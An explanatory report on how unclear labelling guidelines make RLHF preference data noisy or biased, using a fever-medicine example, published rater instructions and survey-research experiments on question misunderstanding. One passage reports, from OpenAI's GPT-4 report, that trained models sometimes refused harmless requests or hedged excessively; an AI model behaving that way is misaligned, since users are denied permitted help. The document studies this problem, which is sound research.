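# Ambiguous Labelling Guidelines as a Source of Noise and Bias in Preference Data

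## How preference labels are collected and where the instructions can be unclear

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these labels because many qualities people want from a language model, such as tact or a sense of how much to explain, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two responses. The rater is usually a person the developer hires through a contractor, but is sometimes another language model. The rater works from a guideline, which is a set of written instructions, definitions and examples that explain how to judge the responses.

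A guideline can have more than one reasonable meaning. Each meaning a rater could reasonably take from it is a reading, and the one its writers wanted raters to apply is the intended reading. Two raters may take different readings of the same sentence and so apply different standards to the same pair of responses. Their answers then go into the same column of the dataset, with no record that the standards differed. Survey researchers know this problem from questionnaires, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling is similar enough to answering a survey for findings from survey research to apply.

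### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers use preference labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can answer users' questions, then collects preference labels and trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers still use RLHF for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where a program cannot catch cases in which raters understand a guideline differently from how its writers meant it.

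Suppose the guideline reads "choose the more helpful response", and a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child. Response A states one dose. Response B explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and asks for the weight before answering (a clarifying question). Raters can all follow the guideline and still disagree. Some will take "helpful" to mean "answers what the parent asked" and choose A, while others will take it to mean "gets the parent to the right dose" and choose B.

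Each choice enters the dataset as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all based on one person's understanding of the instructions.

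The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard tool in statistics for paired comparisons. In words, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. In symbols, with r_A and r_B for the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. During training, the developer adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen response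 leads by a wide margin and grows as the rejected response's lead increases.

The formula takes two texts and the rater's choice as inputs, but not the rater's reason. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's early paper on the method, compared reward models' scores with held-out labels and found that models trained only on helpfulness data predicted raters' choices at very nearly the rates the formula gives. That is good evidence that scores can capture how often raters prefer a response, but it doesn't show which question the raters were answering. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a pair for which the stated task was simply to determine which response is more helpful. A user asked for flavourings for beef patties. The chosen response said that people have put mayonnaise and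 mustard in them, and the rejected one tentatively asked whether the user wanted something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The label doesn't show whether the rater disliked the tentative tone, the specific suggestions, or neither.

In the last step, the language model is trained on new prompts, and only the reward model scores its responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 such prompts, without any human labels. How raters interpreted the instructions can therefore affect the scores even on prompts that no rater saw.

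### What published guidelines tell raters

Few labelling guidelines are public. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert knew of no open model as of 2026 whose developer had released both its full human preference data and the methods for collecting it. The published guidelines range from a few lines to many pages.

Bai and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions for Anthropic's 2022 data relatively short. They wanted to test a training method, not define helpfulness, so they let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The core instruction was to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. On a linked page, they gave more detail and worked examples, and asked workers whether a response was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt"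 to help immediately or to get information that would make it easier to help later. They did not define "helpful" or "reasonable". When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the same pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Loose wording may explain some of the disagreement, but so may hard pairs and hurried workers.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". This definition is easy to apply, but it lets each rater set the standard. For example, a rater without children who compares answers to a parent's question has to imagine being that parent.

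OpenAI asked raters for InstructGPT to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and its guideline lists examples under each word. The excerpt in the paper, about a page long, comes from the final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the reward model's training data, however, so anyone who takes the excerpt as the guideline for that data has the priorities backwards. During the project, the researchers also amended instructions that proved "confusing or inconsistent", so one dataset can hold labels made under several versions.

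All 19 OpenAI raters who answered a satisfaction survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made the task clear, but the raters who labelled the training data gave the same label as each other only 72.6% of the time. Both can be true because a rater who has settled on one reading of the instructions has no reason to find them unclear. Guideline writers therefore learn little by asking raters whether they understood the instructions.

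Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected labels for more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Following an NVIDIA guideline several pages long, raters scored each response on five scales and then chose between the two, giving priority to helpfulness, then correctness, coherence, length and complexity of language. However, the top item, "Helpfulness/Overall", is defined as an overall rating that includes the other four. A rater who marks a response down for a factual error therefore has to decide whether to count the error once, under correctness, or treat it as already counted under helpfulness.

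A more recent example is *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), whose appendix gives the full instructions for 16 raters comparing long research reports. They judged four qualities, each with positive and negative signs to look for, and could start only after matching the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. One negative sign is "hedging without substance", where hedging means marking a statement as uncertain with wording such as "I'm not sure, but". The appendix doesn't explain what gives a hedge substance, so raters had to decide for themselves, perhaps with some help from the practice round.

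Old guidelines matter because researchers keep using the labels collected under them. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the Anthropic data from 2022, and *RightDiff* (2026) trains on HelpSteer3. Labels reused years later still reflect how the original raters interpreted the guidelines.

### Four faults in the wording

Unclear passages in these documents go wrong in different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

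The most common fault is a word with several meanings, and "helpful" is the usual example. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, defines it in two ways for a single collection of labels. Raters who ranked responses judged whether each one answered the prompt "fully and usefully from a user perspective". Raters who scored single responses judged whether each one fulfilled the request and followed instructions. Even within the ranking definition, "fully" and "usefully" can conflict. In the fever example, Response B does not answer fully but may well be the more useful response.

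Other instructions depend on vague thresholds. OpenAI told its raters to rank an output higher if it was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful", provided the subject was not a high-stakes one. Two careful raters can accept that rule and still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly". Numerical thresholds can be ambiguous too. In NVIDIA's guideline, a gap of 0–1 points in helpfulness makes a response "slightly better", 1–2 points "better", and 2 or more "much better", so gaps of exactly one and exactly two points each fit two labels. NVIDIA used two labelling companies, and one company's labels clustered around "better" while the other's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also point out that the second company may have had easier prompts, on which responses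 differ less, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

A guideline can also leave a case out. OpenAI's list of helpful behaviour includes asking for clarification when an instruction is "too confusing". The parent's question about fever medicine is clear but lacks one fact. The list doesn't cover such questions, so one rater will extend the rule to them and another will decide that a clear question deserves an answer.

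The remaining fault is naming two criteria that can conflict without ranking them. Anthropic's "more helpful and honest" works when one response is better on both counts. When one response is thorough but contains a doubtful claim, and the other is careful but short on detail, it is unclear which should win. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by telling workers that "lying isn't helpful", which covers plain falsehoods but not degrees of confidence.

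Ranking the criteria helps only if raters can tell how strictly to apply the ranking. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies human raters, lists helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order", but also asks raters to explain any trade-offs they made between accuracy and harm. A strict order would leave no trade-offs to explain, because accuracy would always take priority. The 2026 instructions for research reports are more definite. Raters judge the report as a whole, and when the four qualities conflict, they use a fixed order that begins with whether the report answers the question.

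One phrase can have more than one of these faults. For example, "too confusing" sets a vague threshold and doesn't cover questions that are clear but incomplete.

### The fever medicine pair under real guidelines

These documents would not all lead to the same label for the parent's question. The last column below is inferred from their wording, not from any experiment.

| Guideline | Wording that bears on the pair | Likely label |
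|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The assistant should ask for more information only "if it's relevant" | B, because weight determines the dose |
| Lambert | The answer "you personally find more useful" | A or B, depending on the rater |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Truthfulness outranks helpfulness, with medical advice named as high-stakes | Probably B, if a single dose counts as misleading |
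| *PLLuM*, ranking task | Answers "fully and usefully" | A on "fully", B on "usefully" |
| Wang and colleagues | A clarifying question can be the best response, but raters skip requests for medical advice | None |

Anthropic's page comes closest to settling the matter because it has a worked example. A user wants to introduce a new dog to their cat, and the assistant asks for a fuller description of the pets. The comment beneath explains that the assistant does not need the description to begin helping. A rater who has read it knows to check whether the answer depends on the missing fact, and can apply the same test when that fact is a child's weight.

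NVIDIA's guideline favours clarifying questions, but its rule on high-risk advice removes the medical prompts where such questions may matter most. A reward model trained on those labels has to apply to medicine whatever it learned from topics such as cooking, travel and code.

### Noise and bias

Label error is the difference between a given label and the one a careful rater would give under the intended reading of the instructions. Some of this error is noise, which averages out as the dataset grows, and the rest is bias, which pushes labels in one direction and remains however large the dataset gets.

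People sometimes change their minds, which is a likely source of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The participants and instructions were the same both times, so differences in how people read the instructions cannot explain the changes. If reversals are equally likely in either direction, collecting more labels will average them out.

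Unclear guidelines can also cause bias. Suppose the guideline is meant to make raters choose B in the fever example, but most raters take "helpful" to mean "answers at once". Ten thousand more labels from the same kind of rater will favour A just as heavily and only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. When raters interpret "helpful" differently, the outcome depends on how many hold each interpretation and on which pairs the interpretations disagree.

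Both definitions assume that the guideline has an intended reading. Anthropic's 2022 guideline mostly lacked one, so a worker who chose the flat answer over the clarifying question on another prompt may not have made a mistake by the project's own standard. A developer who reuses those labels for a medical assistant does have a standard in mind, and the labels can be biased relative to it.

### Unclear guidelines and ambiguous prompts

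The parent in the example left the child's weight out of the prompt, and it would be missing under any guideline. An ambiguous prompt like this leaves raters unsure what the user wanted, whereas an unclear guideline leaves them unsure what the developer wants them to reward.

Ambiguity in the prompt and ambiguity in the labelling instructions can occur separately. If a user asks who "the president" is without naming a country, raters may disagree about which response is correct even when the instruction is clear, such as "choose the response with fewer factual errors". If a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, the question is clear, but raters told only to choose the more "helpful" response may still disagree about whether to prefer a bare number or a paragraph on air pressure. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip tasks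 that were very unclear. They acknowledged that a rater who did not write the prompt may infer the wrong intent.

The fever example has both problems. Response B asks its question because the prompt omits the child's weight, and raters have no rule for crediting that question because the guidelines don't define "helpful". Developers cannot edit what parents type, but they can tell raters how to treat incomplete prompts. Wang and colleagues did this with a rule that when a question is ambiguous, raters should "generally" prefer the response that addresses the ambiguity. In a separate note, they tell raters not to fault a response for ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural interpretation of the prompt. Raters must decide for themselves whether giving a single dose for a child of unknown weight follows such an interpretation.

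## What survey research shows about people answering unclear questions

A rater who must decide what "helpful" covers is in much the same position as a telephone survey respondent who must decide what "household furniture" covers. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, using government surveys to check people's answers against published definitions, which labelling projects usually lack. Their experiments show how often people understand a question differently from how it was intended, and how seldom they notice.

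### Four steps from question to answer

Survey researchers often start from a model by psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which divides answering a question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), searches memory for relevant information (retrieval), combines it into an answer (judgement) and fits that answer to one of the options (mapping). People can skip steps or go back over them. For example, Eckman and colleagues point out that reading the options can change how someone understands the question.

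A rater comparing the fever medicine pair goes through similar stages. In comprehension, the rater has to understand the guideline as well as the parent's question, so they must decide what "helpful" means before comparing the responses. In retrieval, they recall what they know about children's medicines and whatever they can of a guideline they may have read days earlier. In judgement, they weigh A's quick answer against B's caution. In mapping, they turn the result into a click on A or B or, under NVIDIA's guideline, a choice between "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

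An unclear guideline does most of its harm at the comprehension step, because the later steps don't correct a misreading. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "answers at once" can recall the right facts, weigh them carefully and click the option they meant to, and still produce a label that is wrong under the intended reading. Checks on the rater's knowledge or attention won't detect this error. Vague thresholds, such as the line between "slightly better" and "better", instead cause errors at the mapping step, when the rater matches a judgment to an option.

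The model is most useful for sorting errors. Survey researchers have little direct evidence that people go through the four steps in order. Misreadings are prominent in records of people thinking aloud as they answer. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, participants talked their way through rating scales about habits such as drinking alcohol, and the researchers noted about 150 problems. In 64 of them, the participant's interpretation differed from the intended one. Some people thought an item about starting a habit without thinking was about whether they could remember doing it. In only 13, the participant understood the item but doubted their own answer, as when one objected to "frequently" because "for some people, once a week is frequent". These counts cover only the problems, so they don't show how common misreading is among all answers.

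### How often people take a different meaning

William Belson made an early attempt to measure misreading of survey questions in *The Design and Understanding of Survey Questions* (1981). He asked people to explain how they had understood the questions, a forerunner of today's cognitive interviews, and found that many had not understood them as intended. Floyd Fowler showed in 1992 that defining unclear terms changed the survey estimates. But when respondents answer about their own lives, researchers usually can't tell which individual answers are wrong.

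Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad avoided this problem in a 1997 experiment by asking people about fictional lives. Professional interviewers asked respondents questions from US government surveys by telephone, and respondents answered using documents they had been given, such as purchase receipts and floor plans. The agencies had published definitions of the key terms, so each answer was right or wrong. Half the documents described typical cases, such as a receipt for an end table when the question was about purchases of household furniture. The other half described atypical cases, such as an otherwise identical receipt for a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes.

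Some interviewers had to follow a script. If a respondent asked whether a lamp counted, the interviewer could only repeat the question or give a neutral reply such as "We want your interpretation". Other interviewers could explain the terms in their own words whenever they thought it would help. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober compare these results with those of a follow-up experiment that tested three intermediate rules. The table gives accuracy in the atypical cases.

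| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read the script only | 28% |
| Explain in their own words, on request | 55% |
| Read out the official definition, on request | 59% |
| Read out the official definition, on request or unprompted | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, on request or unprompted | 87% |

In the typical cases, accuracy was nearly perfect under every rule. The same question can therefore be clear for one case and unclear for another, so a guideline writer who tests "helpful" on easy pairs will learn little about the hard ones.

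The 28% accuracy rate comes from atypical cases that the researchers chose to be difficult, so it does not estimate how often people misunderstand questions in daily life. It is still surprisingly low, since someone guessing at a yes-or-no question would be right half the time (a few of the questions asked for numbers instead). Respondents who do much worse than that are probably not guessing but sharing a sensible reading that differs from the official one, so their errors are in the same direction.

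Interviews in which the interviewer could explain questions freely lasted more than three times as long as scripted ones. Across the five interviewing rules, accuracy was about seven percentage points higher for each extra minute.

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, then tested whether atypical cases are common enough in real life to matter. Interviewers called 227 people at home and asked them the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was scripted for everyone. In the second, 109 respondents had an interviewer who could explain terms, and the other 118 had another scripted interview. Respondents changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain terms, compared with 11% when both interviews were scripted. The 11% rate is normal for government surveys and probably reflects slips of memory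 and reporting.

The new answers also fitted the definitions better. Respondents who reported a purchase had to list what they had bought. In the scripted interviews, 57% of the listed items met the official definition, compared with 95% when interviewers could explain. One respondent counted five people in the home, including a sister who was away at college. When the second interviewer explained that people away at school didn't count, the respondent changed the answer to four.

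The sponsoring agencies had already pretested all ten questions. Conrad and Schober concluded that pretesting and rewording cannot easily remove such misunderstandings, because no single wording can settle how a term applies to everyone's circumstances. They had no outside records, such as receipts, to check the answers against. The interviewers who could explain terms also encouraged respondents to ask about them, so the results don't separate the effects of the explanations from those of the encouragement. In a national face-to-face survey, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) also found better answers when interviewers could explain terms (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*). Differences between interviewers grew little, if at all, which eased the worry that interviewers would add error by explaining things differently.

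The household study also shows that misunderstandings of a term can cluster on a few points or spread across many. Of the 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses, 130 came from people counting the cost of transporting themselves or of renting a truck, when the definition covered only fees paid to professional movers. These mistakes all inflate the number of people who report moving expenses, and one added sentence might prevent most of them. For furniture, misunderstandings involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition. Some people counted televisions and appliances, while others left out beds or desks in one of their two interviews. Errors like these partly cancel in a total, but preventing them would take a long definition.

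People also misunderstand everyday words in survey questions. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked 125 New Yorkers the tobacco questions from a long-running government survey. They then gave respondents a multiple-choice questionnaire about what the words had meant to them, and had them answer the survey again with standard definitions beside the questions. As Conrad and Schober report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (2005), respondents' understanding differed from the survey designers' on at least one point more than 59% of the time. When asked "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?", some people included cigars, pipes or marijuana, and some left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or hadn't bought themselves. These differences put 10% of respondents in the wrong group, as smokers or non-smokers. *When Do Misunderstandings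 Matter?*, a later paper on 131 of these tobacco interviews, reports that 12% changed their answer to that question once they had a definition.

When someone's understanding differed from the designers', though, their answer was unreliable only 45% of the time. A different interpretation produces a wrong answer only when the two interpretations give different answers for that person. Someone who has never smoked anything, for example, will answer a question about smoking cigarettes correctly even if they think cigars are cigarettes.

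The same should hold for preference labels. Raters with opposite readings of "helpful" will still agree when one response is accurate and complete and the other is nonsense, but they will disagree about pairs like the fever medicine one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well raters label such pairs. Conrad and Schober estimate that about 11% of cases in their household study were atypical. If the same share of preference pairs were atypical, and raters did as well as respondents in the scripted laboratory interviews, about 92% of all labels would match the intended reading, but 72% would be wrong among the pairs where the reading matters.

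### How people fill the gaps

People interpret an unclear question by working out why someone is asking it. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners interpret a speaker's words on the assumption that they are relevant and sufficiently informative. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to questionnaires. Respondents can't ask for clarification, so they treat the form's wording, layout and answer scales as hints. In one experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life. Far more people chose the lower half of the scale when it ran from 0 to 10 than when it ran from −5 to +5, although both scales had eleven points. Respondents apparently took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean outright failure.

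Labelling screens give raters similar hints. NVIDIA's raters scored each response for length and complexity before choosing between the two responses, and some may have concluded that the company cared a good deal about those qualities. A rater who has just judged twenty coding answers on whether they work may then judge the fever medicine answers as solutions too, and find that only A offers one. These are guesses based on the survey findings, and they would need testing on raters.

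Abstract words leave the most room for such guesswork. Smith, of the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, describes research on two terms that are no more abstract than "helpful". "Big government" had four main clusters of meaning for the public, including the welfare state, federal control and bureaucracy. "Confidence", which pollsters use to ask about institutions, also had four, including trust and competence.

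Respondents could avoid guessing by asking what a question means, but they rarely do. In the transcribed part of the household study, they asked for an explanation on 6 of 165 questions, even though interviewers had urged them to ask if they had the slightest doubt. Interviewers gave 96% of their explanations without being asked. This somewhat overstates respondents' reluctance to ask, because interviewers often explained a term before the respondent had spoken.

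Embarrassment and effort might explain why people don't ask what a question means, so Conrad and Schober put the questions on a computer, where anyone could privately see a definition with a click. When the instructions said only that definitions were available, people clicked in 23% of the atypical cases. When the instructions added that they might need the definitions to answer correctly, the figure rose to 83%. Clicking took the same effort both times, so the main obstacle seems to be that people don't suspect that a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning.

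Survey respondents also have little at stake. In another experiment, people searching a website for information, such as the rent for a home with a given number of bedrooms, looked up definitions in 48% of atypical cases. People answering equivalent survey questions did so in 23%. A searcher who misunderstands a word gets the wrong rent, while a respondent's mistake affects the researcher. Raters fall somewhere between the two. Those who realise that a term may be unclear have a reason to check it, because a developer may reject their work or drop them from the project.

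Lind, Schober and Conrad added part of the official definition to the question "How many people live in this house?" When the added part settled the respondent's case, people clicked for the full definition about as often as they did with the plain question (21%, compared with 25%). When it was irrelevant, such as a note that live-in servants count, 43% clicked. The irrelevant detail seems to have made them suspect that "live in" was less simple than it looked.

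People are unlikely to read definitions behind links, and survey respondents often skip written instructions too, especially when they think they already understand the term. Eckman and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. Anthropic's worked example about the dog and the cat was also on a linked page, so many workers may never have seen it.

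Workers who did read the example may have generalised too far from it. Examples in survey questions remind people of things they would otherwise forget, but when the examples are all common items, respondents tend to leave out less common ones. Eckman and colleagues report that labellers also sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. Anthropic's example shows one unnecessary request for information. A worker could conclude that clarifying questions are always a fault, and so choose A in the fever medicine pair.

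### Settling for the first acceptable answer

Some wrong answers come from people who could have worked out the intended meaning but didn't make the effort. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents don't read every option in a long list. Respondents also take more shortcuts as a questionnaire goes on. Some choose the same position on the scale for every item. Others learn that "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start answering "no". Similarly, raters who have to write an explanation every time they choose "much better" may learn to click "better" instead.

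An unclear question encourages satisficing because it takes more work to answer well. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments on two-option questions in Gallup's telephone surveys. The order of the options affected people's choices, usually in favour of the one they heard last. This happened most with questions that were hard to understand, particularly among respondents with the least education.

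Raters comparing responses A and B also choose between two options, but they see both on a screen and can reread them, so the pull towards the last option may not carry over. It seems more likely that raters will favour one position, whether first or last, more strongly when the guideline is hard to apply. Developers can limit this bias by showing each response first in half of cases, which turns a preference for one position into noise.

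Randomizing the order of responses doesn't prevent bias from other shortcuts. A rater who can't tell what "helpful" requires may go by something easy to see, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone, and a response keeps these features whichever side of the screen it is on.

Satisficing and honest misreading can produce identical labels, but they need different remedies. Defining a term helps a rater who has misread it, but a tired rater may skip the added text.

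### How far surveys resemble labelling

Eckman and colleagues base their argument on the similarities between web surveys and data labelling. In both, a person reads some text, chooses from a fixed set of answers, and can misunderstand the question or take shortcuts. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) extend the comparison to RLHF as a whole in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*. They examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and judged RLHF by the standards of survey research. They found that it fell short on several, including construct validity, which is whether an item measures what it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* when they call preference modelling "an act of survey design".

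Labelling also differs from answering a survey, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge, and the differences affect which survey findings a guideline writer can rely on.

Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while raters judge a text in front of them. Findings about memory, such as people forgetting or misdating purchases, should therefore matter less for labels, as should findings about respondents who hide embarrassing facts. Findings about comprehension are more likely to apply, because the best evidence for them comes from a task much like labelling. In the 1997 experiment, people applied somebody else's definition of furniture to somebody else's receipt. The scripted interviewers also gave much the same advice as some labelling guidelines. In the household study, they could answer a puzzled respondent with "Whatever it means to you", and Lambert's instructions define "helpful" as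 whatever the rater personally finds more useful.

Most labelling projects are closer to the scripted interviews than to the flexible ones. According to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), labellers commonly receive a PDF of instructions, with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and then start live work immediately. The accuracy figures for scripted interviews are therefore the more relevant warning for such projects, although the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over.

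Repetition is a bigger difference. A survey respondent interprets "household furniture" once, whereas a rater may apply "helpful" to hundreds of pairs. Practice could help, because seeing many odd cases gives a rater more chances to notice that the word is unclear. But without feedback, a rater may settle on a private rule in the first hour and then apply it to everything. Raters also have more time to become bored and tired.

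A private rule makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians know the problem from interviewers, each of whom can nudge many answers the same way. If each rater supplies m labels, and ρ measures how much more alike one rater's labels are than labels from different raters (0 means no more alike, 1 means identical), the variance of an average grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

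Suppose 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, each label 750 pairs in which one response asks a clarifying question, and the developer wants to know how often raters prefer that response. If ρ is only 0.02, the factor is about 16, and the 30,000 labels are as informative as fewer than 1,900 independent ones. More labels from the same raters would barely help, because the dataset would still reflect only 40 people's understanding of "helpful". Hiring more raters would help, unless most of them misread the word in the same way.

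Survey data and preference data also serve different purposes. A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults who smoke, and opposite mistakes can cancel out in that figure. A reward model learns which features of a response are associated with being chosen. If some raters wrongly reward clarifying questions about medicine and others wrongly penalize them about travel, the overall rate at which clarifying questions are chosen may be correct while the model learns the wrong preference for both topics. Evidence that a survey estimate hardly changed is therefore weak reassurance for someone training a reward model.

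Developers also choose cases differently from survey researchers, who aim to include unusual cases in proportion to how common they are. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that machine learning projects often oversample unusual cases, and that some pick the items on which the current model is least certain. Guidelines may well be hardest to apply to those items. If so, unclear wording would affect a larger share of the labels than the 11% from the household study suggests.

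The hardest difference to settle is what counts as a correct answer. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, separate factual questions, whose answers researchers can in principle check against records, from opinion questions, whose answers they can't. Nearly all the accuracy figures in Conrad and Schober's work come from factual questions. They report that people vary at least as much in how they interpret the terms in opinion questions, but they are unsure whether an interviewer could explain those terms without swaying the opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some people answer without having an opinion, while others form one on the spot. A clearer guideline can help these raters understand the question, but it can't give them a settled preference.

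How much this matters depends on why the developer is asking. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the model should behave. In the first role, raters are supposed to apply the developer's standard, so explaining "helpful" in detail does not introduce bias, and the survey findings on definitions apply almost directly. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF often works this way in practice, with developers telling raters in advance what good behaviour is, which is why they compare it to content moderation as well as to surveys.

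Raters who supply evidence need a clear question, but they should decide the answer themselves. A developer can ask them which response would be more likely to get a child the right dose, but shouldn't tell them that asking clarifying questions usually does. If raters have authority of their own, Conrad and Schober's worry applies fully, because a detailed definition of "better" would replace the opinion the developer set out to collect. A guideline for these raters can still explain the task, for instance by stating whether they should answer for themselves or for the parent who asked.

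## How much labels change with the instructions raters are given

OpenAI has twice named underspecified instructions to raters as a cause of unwanted behaviour in its models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company wrote that a model trained with RLHF could still give advice on committing crimes, or could be too cautious, refusing harmless requests or "excessively hedging". It listed gaps in the raters' instructions as one possible cause. For example, an early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version warned about smoking but suggested tobacco and duty-free shops. OpenAI did not trace the refusal to any particular instruction.

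A year later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave a more direct example from OpenAI's own labels. Some raters ranking responses to users who had brought up self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues explain that raters may fall back on personal biases when instructions leave something out, and that repairing the data often means relabelling it or collecting more. If most raters live in the United States, they may well agree about the hotline, so high inter-rater agreement would not reveal the mistake.

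OpenAI did not publish the instructions in either case, count the affected labels, or compare them with labels collected under clearer instructions. Its accounts are good evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how large it is. To measure its size, researchers would have to randomly assign raters one of two versions of a guideline and have them all label the same pairs. Most published experiments instead change something related to the guideline, such as the screen layout, the form of the answer, or the raters themselves.

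### Changing the wording

In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question they asked raters. The raters compared two short drives by a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted a point, each coin added a point and reaching the goal added 50. Sometimes one drive had collected more points while the other showed better decisions about where to go next, so "Which is better?" had at least two readings. The researchers reworded the question to steer people towards a particular reading.

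People's choices moved towards the chosen reading, but the change was statistically significant only for some readings in some settings. Training people to apply a reading worked better and brought their choices close to it. But when they had to apply that training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the readings at all. The researchers think fatigue may have been the cause. The results suggest that rewording one sentence can shift labels slightly, but not reliably. Participants were choosing between routes, so the effect on judgements of text could be larger or smaller.

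*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* includes a small survey that varied the wording of the prompts being rated but kept the instructions the same. Fifteen participants rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100, and two pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. Average ratings differed by 17.7 points between wordings, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. With so few participants and prompts, the figure is a rough indication at best.

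*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from the American legal system to make language models apply rules more consistently. One adds instructions on how to interpret a rule, modelled on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. The other rewrites the rule repeatedly to make it less ambiguous. Both showed initial promise. However, models can all agree on a reading that the rule's writers never intended.

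None of these experiments gave human raters two versions of a guideline for comparing language model responses. The best evidence on human labels comes from changes in format.

### Changing the screen

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested five layouts of a labelling screen by randomly assigning 917 people in the United States to one layout each. Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000 as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples beforehand and could reopen the definitions at any time, so the experiment varied the layout but not the wording.

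The researchers then trained a language model called BERT separately on the labels from each layout, and tested all the models on labels pooled from the five layouts. Each accuracy figure below is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that raters had put in the category and its accuracy on tweets they had not.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
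|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

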